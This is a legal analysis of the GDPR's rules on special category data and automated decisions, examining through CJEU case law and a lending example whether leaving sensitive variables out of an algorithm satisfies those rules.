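# The GDPR's limits on sensitive personal data, and whether leaving such data out of an algorithm satisfies them

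## Sensitive data under the GDPR and the advice to leave it out

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), is the European Union's main law on handling information about people. It has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers all personal data but sets much tighter limits on certain kinds, including data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. It also restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without real human involvement, and restricts them further when they are based on these kinds of data.

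Many developers and researchers have concluded from this that they should leave sensitive variables out of the model. This is usually thought both to keep the developer compliant with the GDPR and to prevent the model from discriminating. Computer scientists call this exclusion "fairness through unawareness". Critics respond that ordinary data can reveal the same traits, and that a firm with no data on ethnicity cannot easily find out whether its system treats one ethnic group worse than another. EU law has moved partly towards the critics' position, and since July 2026 it has expressly allowed the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias in AI systems, under strict conditions.

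### Basic terms and a running example

Article 4 of the GDPR defines most of its terms. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing is any operation on such data, such as collection, storage, consultation, combination or erasure. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how the processing happens.

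The GDPR consists of 99 articles, which are the law, and 173 recitals, a preamble that sets out the reasons for the rules but "is not itself law" (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*). Judges use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that no article contains. This limits the legal force of the GDPR's most direct statement about discrimination by algorithms, which is in a recital. Under recital 71, controllers who profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, religion, health and similar traits. Article 22, the article on automated decisions that recital 71 accompanies, contains no such statement.

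Goodman and Flaxman note that companies that violate the GDPR can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The law also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Its application form asks for income, employment, existing debts and postcode, and the lender could easily add a question about ethnicity. In the cities where it does business, ethnic groups live largely in different neighbourhoods, so the postcode partly predicts ethnicity. Statisticians call such an input a proxy. The lender is the controller, everything on the form is personal data, and the scoring is profiling. If the software rejects an applicant and no employee looks at the file, the refusal is a solely automated decision. Recital 71 gives nearly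 the same case, the automatic refusal of an online credit application, as its first example.

### What is on the Article 9 list

Article 9(1) covers the following kinds of data:

- data revealing racial or ethnic origin
- data revealing political opinions
- data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs
- data revealing trade union membership
- genetic data
- biometric data, when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely
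- data concerning health
- data concerning a person's sex life or sexual orientation

Lawyers call these special category data. Some categories are broader or narrower than their names suggest. Under recital 35, health data include disease risk and disability as well as diagnoses, whatever the source of the information. Under recital 51, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification. There is a separate dispute over how broadly to read the word "revealing", and whether it can cover something as ordinary as a postcode.

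Article 9's list of sensitive data includes "sex life" but not sex, age, nationality or income. Goodman and Flaxman mistakenly mention "finances" as an example of an Article 9 category. Criminal records are also absent, because Article 10 has a separate rule for them. It allows organisations to process data on convictions and offences only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards.

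European equality law forbids discrimination on a different list of characteristics, which includes sex and age as well as ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains how the two lists overlap in its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* Testing a system for different results by age involves no special category data, while testing it by ethnic origin does. Disability, pregnancy and gender reassignment may count as special category data so far as they concern someone's health. For the lender, then, a question about ethnicity falls under Article 9, a question about past convictions falls under Article 10, and questions about sex or age fall under neither, even though equality law protects both traits. Developers tend to call all of these "sensitive variables", a convenient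 term that obscures the differences in how the GDPR treats them.

### Why the law singles these data out

The EU's previous data protection law, Directive 95/46/EC of 1995, already had a list of sensitive data. Its Article 8 required member states to prohibit the processing of data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, and of data concerning health or sex life. The directive took effect only through national laws, which varied, whereas the GDPR applies directly in every member state. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Sensitive data and lawful processing*, the GDPR added genetic data and biometric data used to identify people, and kept the permitted grounds for processing broadly as they were, with somewhat wider ones for health care. The two laws' provisions are similar enough that the Court of Justice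 of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted both in a single case about online orders of medicines, the *Lindenapotheke* judgment (2024).

Recital 51 explains that these data receive special treatment because they are "by their nature, particularly sensitive in relation to fundamental rights and freedoms", and their use could create significant risks to those rights. One of the rights is data protection itself, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects alongside respect for private life. The other obvious one is equal treatment, and recital 71 lists nearly all the Article 9 traits when it discusses discriminatory effects. Recital 54 reflects both concerns when it says that health data an authority processes in the public interest should not end up being used for other purposes by "employers or insurance and banking companies".

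Still, Article 9 should not be read as a list of discrimination grounds, which the Charter sets out separately in Article 21. Article 21 names sex, age, language, property and birth, none of which appear in Article 9(1), but it does not name trade union membership, which Article 9(1) does.

### A prohibition with ten exceptions

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless at least one of the ten exceptions in its second paragraph, lettered (a) to (j), applies. If none applies, a controller may not process the data, no matter how useful they would be or how securely it would store them.

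Four of the ten have little to do with scoring systems. They cover emergencies in which a person cannot consent, the membership records of political, religious and trade union bodies, legal claims and court proceedings, and threats to public health. The other six could matter to someone building a decision-making system.

Exception (a) is explicit consent. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. For special category data, it must also be explicit and refer to specified purposes. The hard part for a lender is ensuring that consent is freely given. Under recital 42, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment. Under recital 43, it is presumed not to be free if a contract depends on it although the contract does not require it. An applicant who must tick the ethnicity box to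 have the application considered has therefore not freely consented. If the question is optional, an applicant who answers it may well have consented, but can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. National law can also rule out consent for some uses.

In employment, social security and social protection, exception (b) covers processing that a controller needs for its specific rights or legal obligations, such as an employer's duties towards disabled staff. The exception applies only as far as a law or collective agreement authorises the processing, so an employer cannot rely on its own view that the data would improve its hiring model.

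Exception (e) covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The CJEU has kept it narrow, so people who build datasets from social media can rely on it less than they might expect. In *Schrems v Meta*, the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion, and the Austrian Supreme Court asked how the exception applied to personalised advertising on Facebook. In its October 2024 judgment, the CJEU interpreted the exception restrictively, as the German lawyer Thomas Helbing notes in his summary of recent CJEU judgments.

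Exception (g), substantial public interest, has the widest wording, but the processing must have a basis in EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate to its aim and provide specific safeguards. A private company therefore cannot rely on its own judgment that its project serves the public and has to find a statute that supports the processing. According to the ICO, the UK, which kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, lists 23 such conditions in a schedule to its Data Protection Act 2018, and a controller must meet one of them.

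Exception (h) covers health care, including diagnosis, treatment, managing health systems and assessing whether an employee is fit to work. The processing must be based on law or on a contract with a health professional, and someone bound by professional secrecy must carry it out or take responsibility for it. A hospital could use this exception for a model that ranks patients by urgency, but a lender could not use it to process an applicant's medical history.

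The last of the six, exception (j), covers archiving, scientific or historical research, and statistics. It is narrow, even though all machine learning is statistics in some sense. The controller again needs a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards. Recital 162 also describes statistical purposes as ones whose results do not support decisions about particular individuals, and the lender's scores are meant to support such decisions.

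None of the ten exceptions mentions testing a model for bias, and lawyers disagree about whether any of them covers it.

### A legal basis under Article 6 as well

An Article 9 exception lifts only the special prohibition. Like all processing of personal data, the processing still needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1): consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party where the person's interests do not outweigh them.

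In case C-667/21, decided on 21 December 2023, the CJEU held that processing under Article 9's health care exception is lawful only if it also satisfies at least one of the conditions in Article 6(1). For some years before that, it was arguable that an Article 9 exception was enough by itself. According to a summary by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, the case concerned a German medical service that writes reports on fitness for work for a health insurance fund. It wrote one about a member of its own IT department, who sued for damages on the ground that an outside service should have assessed him. The Court accepted that the health care exception could cover a service that assesses its own employee.

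Strictly, that ruling is about health data and exception (h). The National Law Review's *CJEU rules processing sensitive data and compensation under GDPR* reports it as a rule for all sensitive data. datenrecht.ch concedes that the Court did not put it so generally, but sees no other way to understand the ruling. In the UK, the amended *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* settles the question by lifting the prohibition only if the processing is based on Article 6(1) and one of the exceptions applies.

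The double requirement leaves the lender few grounds for using ethnicity. For income and debts, it can rely on the contract the applicant wants to enter or on its legitimate interest in being repaid. Companies commonly process data on these two bases, but Article 9(2) has no counterpart to either. To use ethnicity, the lender needs the applicant's explicit consent or a law that provides for the use.

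### Where the advice to exclude comes from

No article of the GDPR requires a developer to remove a variable from a model. The advice to do so is an inference, which people have reached in several ways.

The shortest argument for leaving sensitive data out starts from Article 9, which prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. Collection counts as processing, so a lender needs an exception as soon as the first applicant answers a question about ethnicity. There are few exceptions, and consent is an unreliable one, so the easy way to comply is not to ask. This is sound practical advice about what the lender collects, but it is usually given without distinguishing collection from exclusion in the computer scientist's sense, which concerns what goes into the model. A hospital, for example, may lawfully hold ethnicity data for treatment and still keep them out of its scheduling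 software.

Data minimisation is a second reason to leave sensitive data out. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, and recital 39 adds that a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. Unlike Article 9, this principle applies to all personal data, including sex and age.

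The CJEU applied it to gender in January 2025. The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers who bought tickets online to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", so that it could address them in the customary way in its messages. Mousse, an association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which found nothing wrong in 2021. Mousse then went to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the CJEU. According to the CJEU's press release *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the Court found that addressing customers this way was not "objectively indispensable" to a contract of carriage, because the company could use a generic, inclusive form of address for everyone. The company also could not rely on its legitimate interests if it had not told customers what those interests were, if it processed more data than was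 strictly necessary, or if customers' fundamental rights prevailed, in particular because of a risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity.

Paragraph 28 of the judgment, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces on its page *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, contains the general test. Processing is not necessary where the controller could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less. A developer could easily read this as a reason to leave a personal characteristic out of a model. If the lender's model predicts repayment equally well without the applicant's sex, the lender does not need to know it under this test.

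*Mousse* applies less directly to a scoring model than it may seem, though. The case was about a form of address, which did not affect anyone's chance of getting a train ticket. The Court did not consider a controller whose predictions get worse without the variable, or one that wants the variable to check its own decisions. Which data the minimisation principle allows a controller to hold always depends on the purpose.

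The third route is the research literature, where the inference came to be presented as what the law says. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) devotes a section to what it calls GDPR recommendations against algorithmic discrimination. It says the GDPR recommends not using the sensitive variable, but cites no article for this. The experiment that follows uses 1994 census records of about 48,000 Americans to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and removes gender to follow the recommendation. Article 9 does not list gender. Any objection under the GDPR to using it would have to come from data minimisation or the general principle of fairness, and the paper discusses neither.

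Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), who work in the research arm of the insurer AXA, make a stronger claim in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*. They write that many current legal standards demand the removal of sensitive attributes, and that EU law enforces this through the GDPR, which for many uses "strictly prohibits the storing and processing" of a list of protected attributes. They cite the regulation as a whole. Their description is reasonably accurate for Article 9(1), though it omits the exceptions. But their main example is a system that proposes starting salaries from CVs, and the sensitive attribute in it is again gender, which Article 9(1) does not list.

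Ruf and Detyniecki connect leaving out sensitive data to an older idea that legal scholars call anti-classification, which holds that a decision-maker should not sort people by a protected trait at all. That connection probably explains much of the appeal of exclusion, which looks like the technical version of a principle people already accept. Anyone can also check that the data was left out by reading the list of inputs.

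Neither paper recommends excluding sensitive data. Both say the law requires it, and they use this to argue that the law is inadequate. A reader who knows the GDPR only through such papers will think it requires deleting columns of sensitive data.

In 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, Goodman and Flaxman pointed out that its rules on profiling with sensitive data could be read in two ways. Under the "minimal interpretation", the rules concern only algorithms that directly use explicitly sensitive variables, while the maximal one also covers any variables correlated with them. The advice to leave sensitive data out assumes the minimal interpretation, which Goodman and Flaxman thought would make the GDPR's protection against discrimination ineffective.

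### What the UK regulator says about removal

The ICO asks "Should we just remove all sensitive data?", using "sensitive data" to cover both special category data and protected characteristics. It answers that removing particular attributes "will not necessarily achieve the intended outcome", because other variables may correlate with them and allow a model to reproduce the same patterns. In its example, a model that helps to decide on redundancies uses data that include working hours but not gender. If more women than men in the sector work part-time, the model may still discriminate by gender.

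An example about a bank closely resembles the lender's case. The bank trains a system on data about past borrowers, including their occupation, income, age and repayment record, and finds in testing that the system tends to give women lower credit scores. The ICO offers two explanations. The training data may include too few women, so the model mostly fits the patterns that predict repayment by men. Or the data may reflect a time when prejudiced staff turned women down more often. Either problem could arise even if gender were not an input.

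The guidance gives the example of a system that sorts job applicants without knowing who has a disability. Such a system cannot account for how a disability affects the other information about an applicant, so it may be more likely to discriminate indirectly. The ICO says that including disability status may be more effective. But if the system makes decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the employer needs explicit consent or a suitable public interest condition. The ICO also says that organisations should balance data minimisation against the aim of reducing bias, and that processing extra data is likely to be appropriate where they are "genuinely useful to protect minorities".

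This guidance is limited evidence about EU law, because the ICO enforces the UK version of the GDPR and its views do not bind authorities or courts in the EU. The ICO also says that it is not giving guidance on the UK's Equality Act, and that complying with data protection law does not guarantee compliance with equality law, or the other way round. Still, the relevant provisions are nearly the same in both versions of the GDPR, and the ICO does not treat removing sensitive data as required by the GDPR or as enough to prevent discrimination.

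### The exclusion argument

Advocates of exclusion rarely write out their reasoning in full. Put as strongly as the sources allow, it has three premises:

1. The GDPR forbids basing automated decisions about people on special category data, with narrow exceptions.
2. A model without the sensitive variable neither processes such data nor bases decisions on them.
3. A decision that is not based on a trait does not discriminate on it.

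From these it follows that a model without sensitive variables complies with the GDPR's rules on sensitive data and does not discriminate.

The first premise comes from Article 22(4). Under that provision, solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects "shall not be based on special categories of personal data" unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions also require suitable safeguards. The second premise is partly a claim about how models work and partly a claim about what "processes" and "based on" mean in law. The third belongs to equality law. It turns an argument about data protection into one about fairness, and it lets people apply the argument to sex and age, which the first premise does not cover.

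On this argument, the lender has no special category data and needs no Article 9 exception, because it does not ask about ethnicity. Its refusals would not be based on ethnicity either, because its software scores applicants on income, debts, employment and postcode. Two applicants with the same entries on the form would get the same score whatever their ethnicity, so neither would have grounds to complain of discrimination.

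The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that the lender has no need for the data outside scoring. But a lender might also want a record of its applicants' ethnicity to check whether it turns down one group more often than another, and a regulator or a court might one day ask whether it does.

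## Ordinary data that reveal a sensitive trait

A dataset without any sensitive variable can still contain special category data. For ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and trade union membership, Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" the trait, which can include ordinary data that do not state it outright. The CJEU has interpreted the article broadly in a series of judgments since 2022. A lender that never records ethnicity may therefore still hold data on ethnicity, contrary to what the second premise of the exclusion argument assumes. It remains unclear whether a postcode is enough to count as such data.

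National courts referred all the main cases to the CJEU. The CJEU interprets the GDPR, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the facts, so the CJEU often sets a test without deciding whether the data in dispute reveal a sensitive trait.

### A partner's name

*OT* (case C-184/20), decided on 1 August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. Heads of organisations that received public money had to declare their private interests, and the country's Chief Ethics Commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. The case arose when the authorities sanctioned someone for not filing a declaration, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference*.

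The CJEU accepted that a partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader who sees that a man has declared another man as his partner can deduce something about the sexual orientation of both. The wording of Article 9(1) made it unclear whether the article covers such indirect disclosure. The word "revealing" fits it, but the article lists sexual orientation under "concerning", which seems to require a closer link between the data and the trait.

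The Court read both parts of the list the same way. It pointed out that the GDPR's definition of data concerning health uses the verb "reveal". It also relied on the purpose of Article 9, which is to give extra protection where processing could interfere especially seriously with private life. That protection would be much less effective if the article did not cover indirect disclosure. Publishing data that are "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation is therefore processing of special category data, even when the aim is to expose conflicts of interest.

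The deduction in *OT* is very easy, since it needs only two names and a stated relationship. The judgment establishes that indirect disclosure counts but gives little guidance on weaker inferences.

### Visits to websites and apps

*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), decided on 4 July 2023, arose from a 2019 decision by Germany's Federal Cartel Office. Facebook's operator collected and used data on its users' visits to other companies' websites and apps, and linked the data to their Facebook accounts. Some of those sites and apps related to Article 9 traits, as a dating app or a political party's website would.

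The CJEU held that a visit may in some cases reveal a sensitive trait even if the user types nothing in. It also held that it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the controller is trying to obtain it. The Court reasoned that Article 9(1) aims to prohibit this processing whatever its stated purpose, because of the risks to people's rights.

The German court still had to determine whether the data "actually allow such information to be revealed". Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) rightly criticizes the Court for giving little guidance on this. Opening one news article about HIV reveals almost nothing about the reader, while logging in to a patients' forum every evening reveals a lot. The judgment gives no method for deciding cases that fall between these two.

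If a controller collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's prohibition. This is a serious problem for anyone who gathers browsing logs or scrapes text from the web. It is less serious for the lender, which can keep or drop each field on its form.

### Orders for medicines

*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), which the Court decided on 4 October 2024, is the clearest of the three on how certain an inference has to be. A German pharmacist had been selling medicines on Amazon's marketplace since 2017 that only pharmacies may sell but that customers can buy without a prescription. A rival pharmacist sued him for unfair competition, arguing that he was processing health data without making sure that customers could consent first. Two German courts agreed with the rival. The Federal Court of Justice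 was less sure, because people who buy medicine without a prescription may be buying it for someone else, whom the seller may be unable to identify.

Advocate General Szpunar, who gave the Court a non-binding opinion before it decided, shared the doubt. He proposed that the orders were not health data insofar as they allowed "only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" about the customer's health (Fratini 2024, on the blog EU Law Analysis).

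The CJEU did not follow him. Under its test, data count as health data if they can reveal health information "by means of an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". An order meets this test because it links a medicine, and so the conditions the medicine treats, to a person's name and address. The Court added that the orders are health data even if the medicine is for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability". If the medicine is for someone else, the order may reveal that person's health instead, for instance when the parcel goes to another address or the customer mentions a relative.

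Online pharmacies remained legal after the judgment. The Court noted that a pharmacy could rely on explicit consent or on the health care exception. A bookshop or supermarket in the same position could rely only on explicit consent.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

*Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press*, which the CJEU decided on 2 December 2025, concerned a false advertisement on a Romanian advertising site. An unknown user had posted the advertisement, which presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court repeated its broad definition of special category data, citing a 2023 judgment against Poland about judges' independence and private lives, and held that the definition covers even a false statement about someone's sex life.

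*Russmedia* also made it harder for the operator of a marketplace to plead that it did not know an advertisement contained sensitive data. The operator must identify such advertisements before it publishes them, and refuse those that lack the person's explicit consent or another exception, according to the operative part of the ruling in FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23*. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, observes that the judgment relies on its specific facts and that the limits of the category of sensitive data "might not be clear cut". The case concerned publication to the whole internet, so it would be hard to derive from it a general duty to search every database for hidden traits.

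The CJEU first set a real limit in this line of judgments in *Case C-474/24* (2026), known as *NADA Austria* and decided on 14 July. Austrian law requires the anti-doping authorities to publish the names of athletes they ban, along with the sport, the violation and the length of the ban. Four athletes objected, arguing in part that these were health data. Bastianon (2025) describes how two Advocates General had already taken contrasting approaches to such publications, one of them in an earlier case that the Court dismissed on procedural grounds.

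The Court repeated the test from *Lindenapotheke* almost word for word and then found that most of the information did not meet it. A doping ban is in principle not health data, because nothing in the announcement connects the violation to the athlete's state of health. The Court said that even the name of the banned substance in an athlete's body is "generally insufficient" to reveal information about health, though it may do so when someone combines it with other information. The Court's example is an athlete who takes a substance for a particular medical condition but has not applied for permission to use it as treatment.

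The Court treats an order for hay fever tablets as revealing more about health than a steroid in an athlete's blood, most plausibly because people normally buy medicine to treat an illness, so an order suggests one, whereas athletes normally take banned substances to win. If that is right, the Court considers what a piece of information usually indicates, and a conceivable inference is not enough. The Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht concludes in its *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) that the same information can be neutral in one context and special category data in another.

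The athletes still have some protection, because the rest of the GDPR applies to personal data outside Article 9. According to the CJEU's *The online publication of the names of professional athletes who have infringed* (2026), it must still be possible to weigh the interests involved before publication.

### Four possible tests

The judgments can be read against four tests for when ordinary data become special category data.

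Under the broadest reading, data are sensitive whenever a sensitive trait could be inferred from them. The best argument for this reading is that the danger depends on what the data could disclose and to whom, which a controller cannot fully control. Data leak, companies sell them, and staff with other motives get access. A rule that applied only after misuse would come too late for the person in *OT* whose partner's name was already online. The objection is that nearly all data permit some inference about an Article 9 trait. Someone could guess ethnic origin and religion from a name, health from a grocery bill, and income, ethnicity and voting from a street address. If all of these were special category data, ordinary commerce would need explicit consent at every step. People would click through the requests, and the category would no longer distinguish data that need extra protection.

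A test of intention would avoid this, but the Court rejected intention as a requirement in *Meta Platforms* and again in *Lindenapotheke*. Under such a test, data would count as sensitive only if the controller wanted to learn the trait. Customers' addresses would count if a shop used them to guess religion, but not if it kept them to deliver parcels. Controllers know their own purposes, so they could comply without studying every correlation in their data. Article 9(1) contains a test of this kind for biometric data, which count only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. The legislature attached a purpose to nothing else on the list, which is an argument against extending the test to other data.

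Data can count as sensitive even if nobody has drawn the inference, because the Court's phrase "capable of revealing" describes what the data permit. In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court asked only what the orders could reveal, without asking whether the pharmacist had ever thought about a customer's illnesses. This reasoning rules out a test based on whether someone has actually drawn the inference, although the Court has never explicitly rejected one. The arguments for such a test are that it is odd to call a trait revealed when no one knows it, and that an actual inference leaves evidence, such as a score or a label in a marketing file.

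The remaining candidate test is reliability, which Szpunar proposed. A guess that is barely better than chance discloses very little, so treating it like a medical record seems excessive. A reliability test also addresses the objection that everything is sensitive. But someone has to choose a threshold, and controllers would have an incentive to describe their inferences as unreliable. The test also doesn't protect people from unreliable conclusions about them, which may harm them as much as accurate ones would.

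The Court's position is closest to the first test, with a minimum threshold. It has rejected any need for certainty, but it has never said that the faintest correlation is enough, and *NADA Austria* is hard to explain unless some inferences are too weak or too remote to count. Once data point to a trait, it is no defence that they are wrong about the particular person. That is separate from how strongly the data must point to the trait, for which the Court has given no figure.

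In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman described two readings of the rules on sensitive data. The Court has rejected the minimal reading, under which only explicitly sensitive variables count, but has not adopted the maximal one.

### Surnames, postcodes and other hard cases

If a controller has no interest in a trait and draws no conclusions about it, the data are not special category data under either the intention test or the actual-inference test. The disagreement in the following cases is about how much inference the Court's broader test requires.

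Some surnames are common in one ethnic or religious group and rare elsewhere, while others reveal almost nothing about ethnicity or religion. In *OT*, which also concerned names, the sensitive information came from the relationship between two people, and the conclusion was close to certain. A surname supports only a statistical guess, which may be wrong because of marriage, adoption or a distant ancestor, so *OT* is not a precedent for surnames. The Court has not decided whether a surname alone reveals ethnic origin. If it held that a surname does, nearly every customer list in Europe would contain special category data, which alone makes such a ruling unlikely.

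Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a hypothetical city but 60% of the residents of one postcode. Knowing that an applicant lives there triples the probability that he or she belongs to the minority, but assuming so would be wrong for four residents in ten. If the applicant also has a surname that is six times as common in the minority as among other people, the odds rise from 60:40, or 1.5 to 1, to 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90% (provided the surname is equally telling in every neighbourhood). The two fields together are much stronger evidence than either alone. *NADA Austria* expressly allows for this, since information that is harmless alone may qualify as sensitive in combination.

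A postcode where 98% of residents belong to the majority predicts ethnic origin far better than the mixed one does, and Article 9 protects the majority's ethnic origin too. If reliability were the only test, a postcode would be special category data for residents of uniform neighbourhoods and ordinary data for everyone else, even within one dataset. No court has said this. A court could avoid this result by saying that a postcode describes an area and reveals nothing about a particular resident, but this is less convincing once the lender attaches the postcode to a named applicant.

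The law on shopping histories is partly settled. The Court has held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, with or without a prescription. Its reasoning extends easily to monthly purchases of blood glucose test strips, fairly easily to religious books, and less easily to halal meat, which people of any religion may buy. Bank statements are a worse problem for a lender than postcodes, because a regular payment to a trade union reveals membership with almost no inference.

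The law is more settled on wrong inferences than on the other situations here. Under *Meta Platforms* and *Lindenapotheke*, information can be special category data whether or not it is correct, and *Russmedia* applied that rule to a deliberate lie. If a company's file labels a Catholic customer as Muslim, the label is special category data about that customer.

The hardest case is a pattern inside a trained model. Suppose that while the lender's software scores an applicant, it computes an intermediate number that tends to be high for members of one ethnic group. No one designed the number to do this, no one reads it, and the software discards it once the score is ready. Under the broadest test, it could still count as sensitive data, because it relates to an identified applicant, someone who examined the software could learn to infer ethnicity from it, and the lender's lack of interest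 is no defence. The opposing argument is that a number reveals nothing if nobody knows what it means. To discover that it tracks ethnicity, someone would have to compare it with the known ethnicity of many applicants, and the lender has no such records. The "intellectual operation" in the Court's test seems to be something a person could do with information already available, though the Court has not said whose information counts.

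The CJEU has not decided a case like this. The answer may matter less in practice than it seems, because the pattern comes from the inputs. If income, employment, debts and postcode together reveal an applicant's ethnicity, the lender is processing special category data as soon as it collects this data, regardless of what the model does with it.

### The attempt to narrow Article 9(1)

In November 2025, the European Commission came close to proposing a law that would overrule this line of cases. The change appeared in a leaked internal draft of the Data Omnibus, a proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws. The privacy organisation noyb, founded by Maximilian Schrems, published the draft beside the current law in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025). Article 9(1) would have covered only data that "directly reveals in relation to a specific data subject"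 a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. The draft would also have limited health data to data that directly reveal information specifically about someone's health status. Genetic data and biometric data for identification would have stayed covered without the new condition.

Two added phrases would have narrowed the protection most. "Directly" would have excluded deduced traits, and "in relation to a specific data subject" would have given the lender a good argument that a postcode describes only a neighbourhood. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives the example that a visit to a health clinic would no longer have been sensitive, while an explicit statement such as "I am Muslim" would have been. It also predicted that data from profiling and inference would lose protection.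 That is less certain than it sounds, because once a company has written "probably Muslim" in a customer's file, the entry states the trait quite directly, even though the evidence was indirect.

The change was attractive for developers because a dataset with no explicit record of a trait would rarely have contained special category data. This would have made the first half of the second premise nearly true by statute. The change would also have removed protection from many of the people in the cases above, including the pharmacy's customers. Ruth Boardman, a partner at Bird & Bird, described it as a step back from *Lindenapotheke*, according to *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anu Talus, who chaired the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities,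 told the IAPP that such a change would be "concerning".

The Commission dropped the text before it published its formal proposal later that month. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, quotes Talus as "quite relieved". On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on the rest of the proposal in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council still has to agree on a final text with the European Parliament, and until then Article 9(1) applies as the Court has interpreted it.

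### The lender's postcodes

The lender that never asked about ethnicity therefore cannot assume that it holds no ethnicity data, even if its purpose is innocent and some of the inferences would be wrong. Its best argument is that a postcode alone is usually too weak an indicator of any one applicant's ethnic origin. That argument is reasonable after *NADA Austria*, though it is much stronger for a mixed neighbourhood than for one where almost everybody belongs to the same group.

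But a lender also holds its applicants' names and full addresses, if only to know who owes it money. Keeping the name out of the scoring model makes no difference at this stage, because storage is also processing, and the name and postcode are in the same customer record. If a court found that the record as a whole reveals ethnic origin, the lender would need explicit consent or a law that provides for the processing, just as if it had asked about ethnicity. It could not easily avoid this requirement by deleting the postcode, since other fields may carry some of the same information. If the lender deliberately used names and postcodes to estimate ethnicity, even to check its own decisions for bias, it would lose its best argument for treating them as ordinary data.

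## When an automated decision is "based on" sensitive data

Even if the lender's customer records reveal ethnic origin, its refusals are not necessarily based on ethnic origin. Article 9 covers everything a controller does with special category data, including storing them, whereas Article 22(4) prohibits only solely automated decisions "based on" such data. The rule in premise 1 of the exclusion argument comes from Article 22(4), and premise 2 is that a model without an ethnicity field cannot break that rule. Premise 1 is true of the decisions that Article 22 covers, though these are fewer than many developers assume. Whether premise 2 is true depends on the meaning of "based on", which the CJEU has not yet interpreted.

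### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. The 1995 directive turned this into a general right.

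The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. The court held that Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. Refusing an online loan application is significant enough, but choosing which advertisement someone sees usually is not.

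Although Article 22 is worded as a "right", the CJEU interprets it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The lender therefore cannot automate its refusals and exempt only the applicants who object.

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person actually makes the decision. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of data protection authorities that preceded the EDPB, explained this in guidelines known as WP251, which the EDPB endorsed in 2018. Human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", as Rijo quotes the guidelines, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. An employee who reads the file, calls the applicant and sometimes lends despite a low score meets this standard, but one who approves 200 computed refusals in an afternoon does not.

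In that last case, none of Article 22 applies, including paragraph 4, the GDPR's special rule on basing decisions on sensitive data. Premise 1 therefore holds only for decisions that no human really makes. The lender would still need an Article 9 exception to show the employee an applicant's ethnicity, and equality law would still apply.

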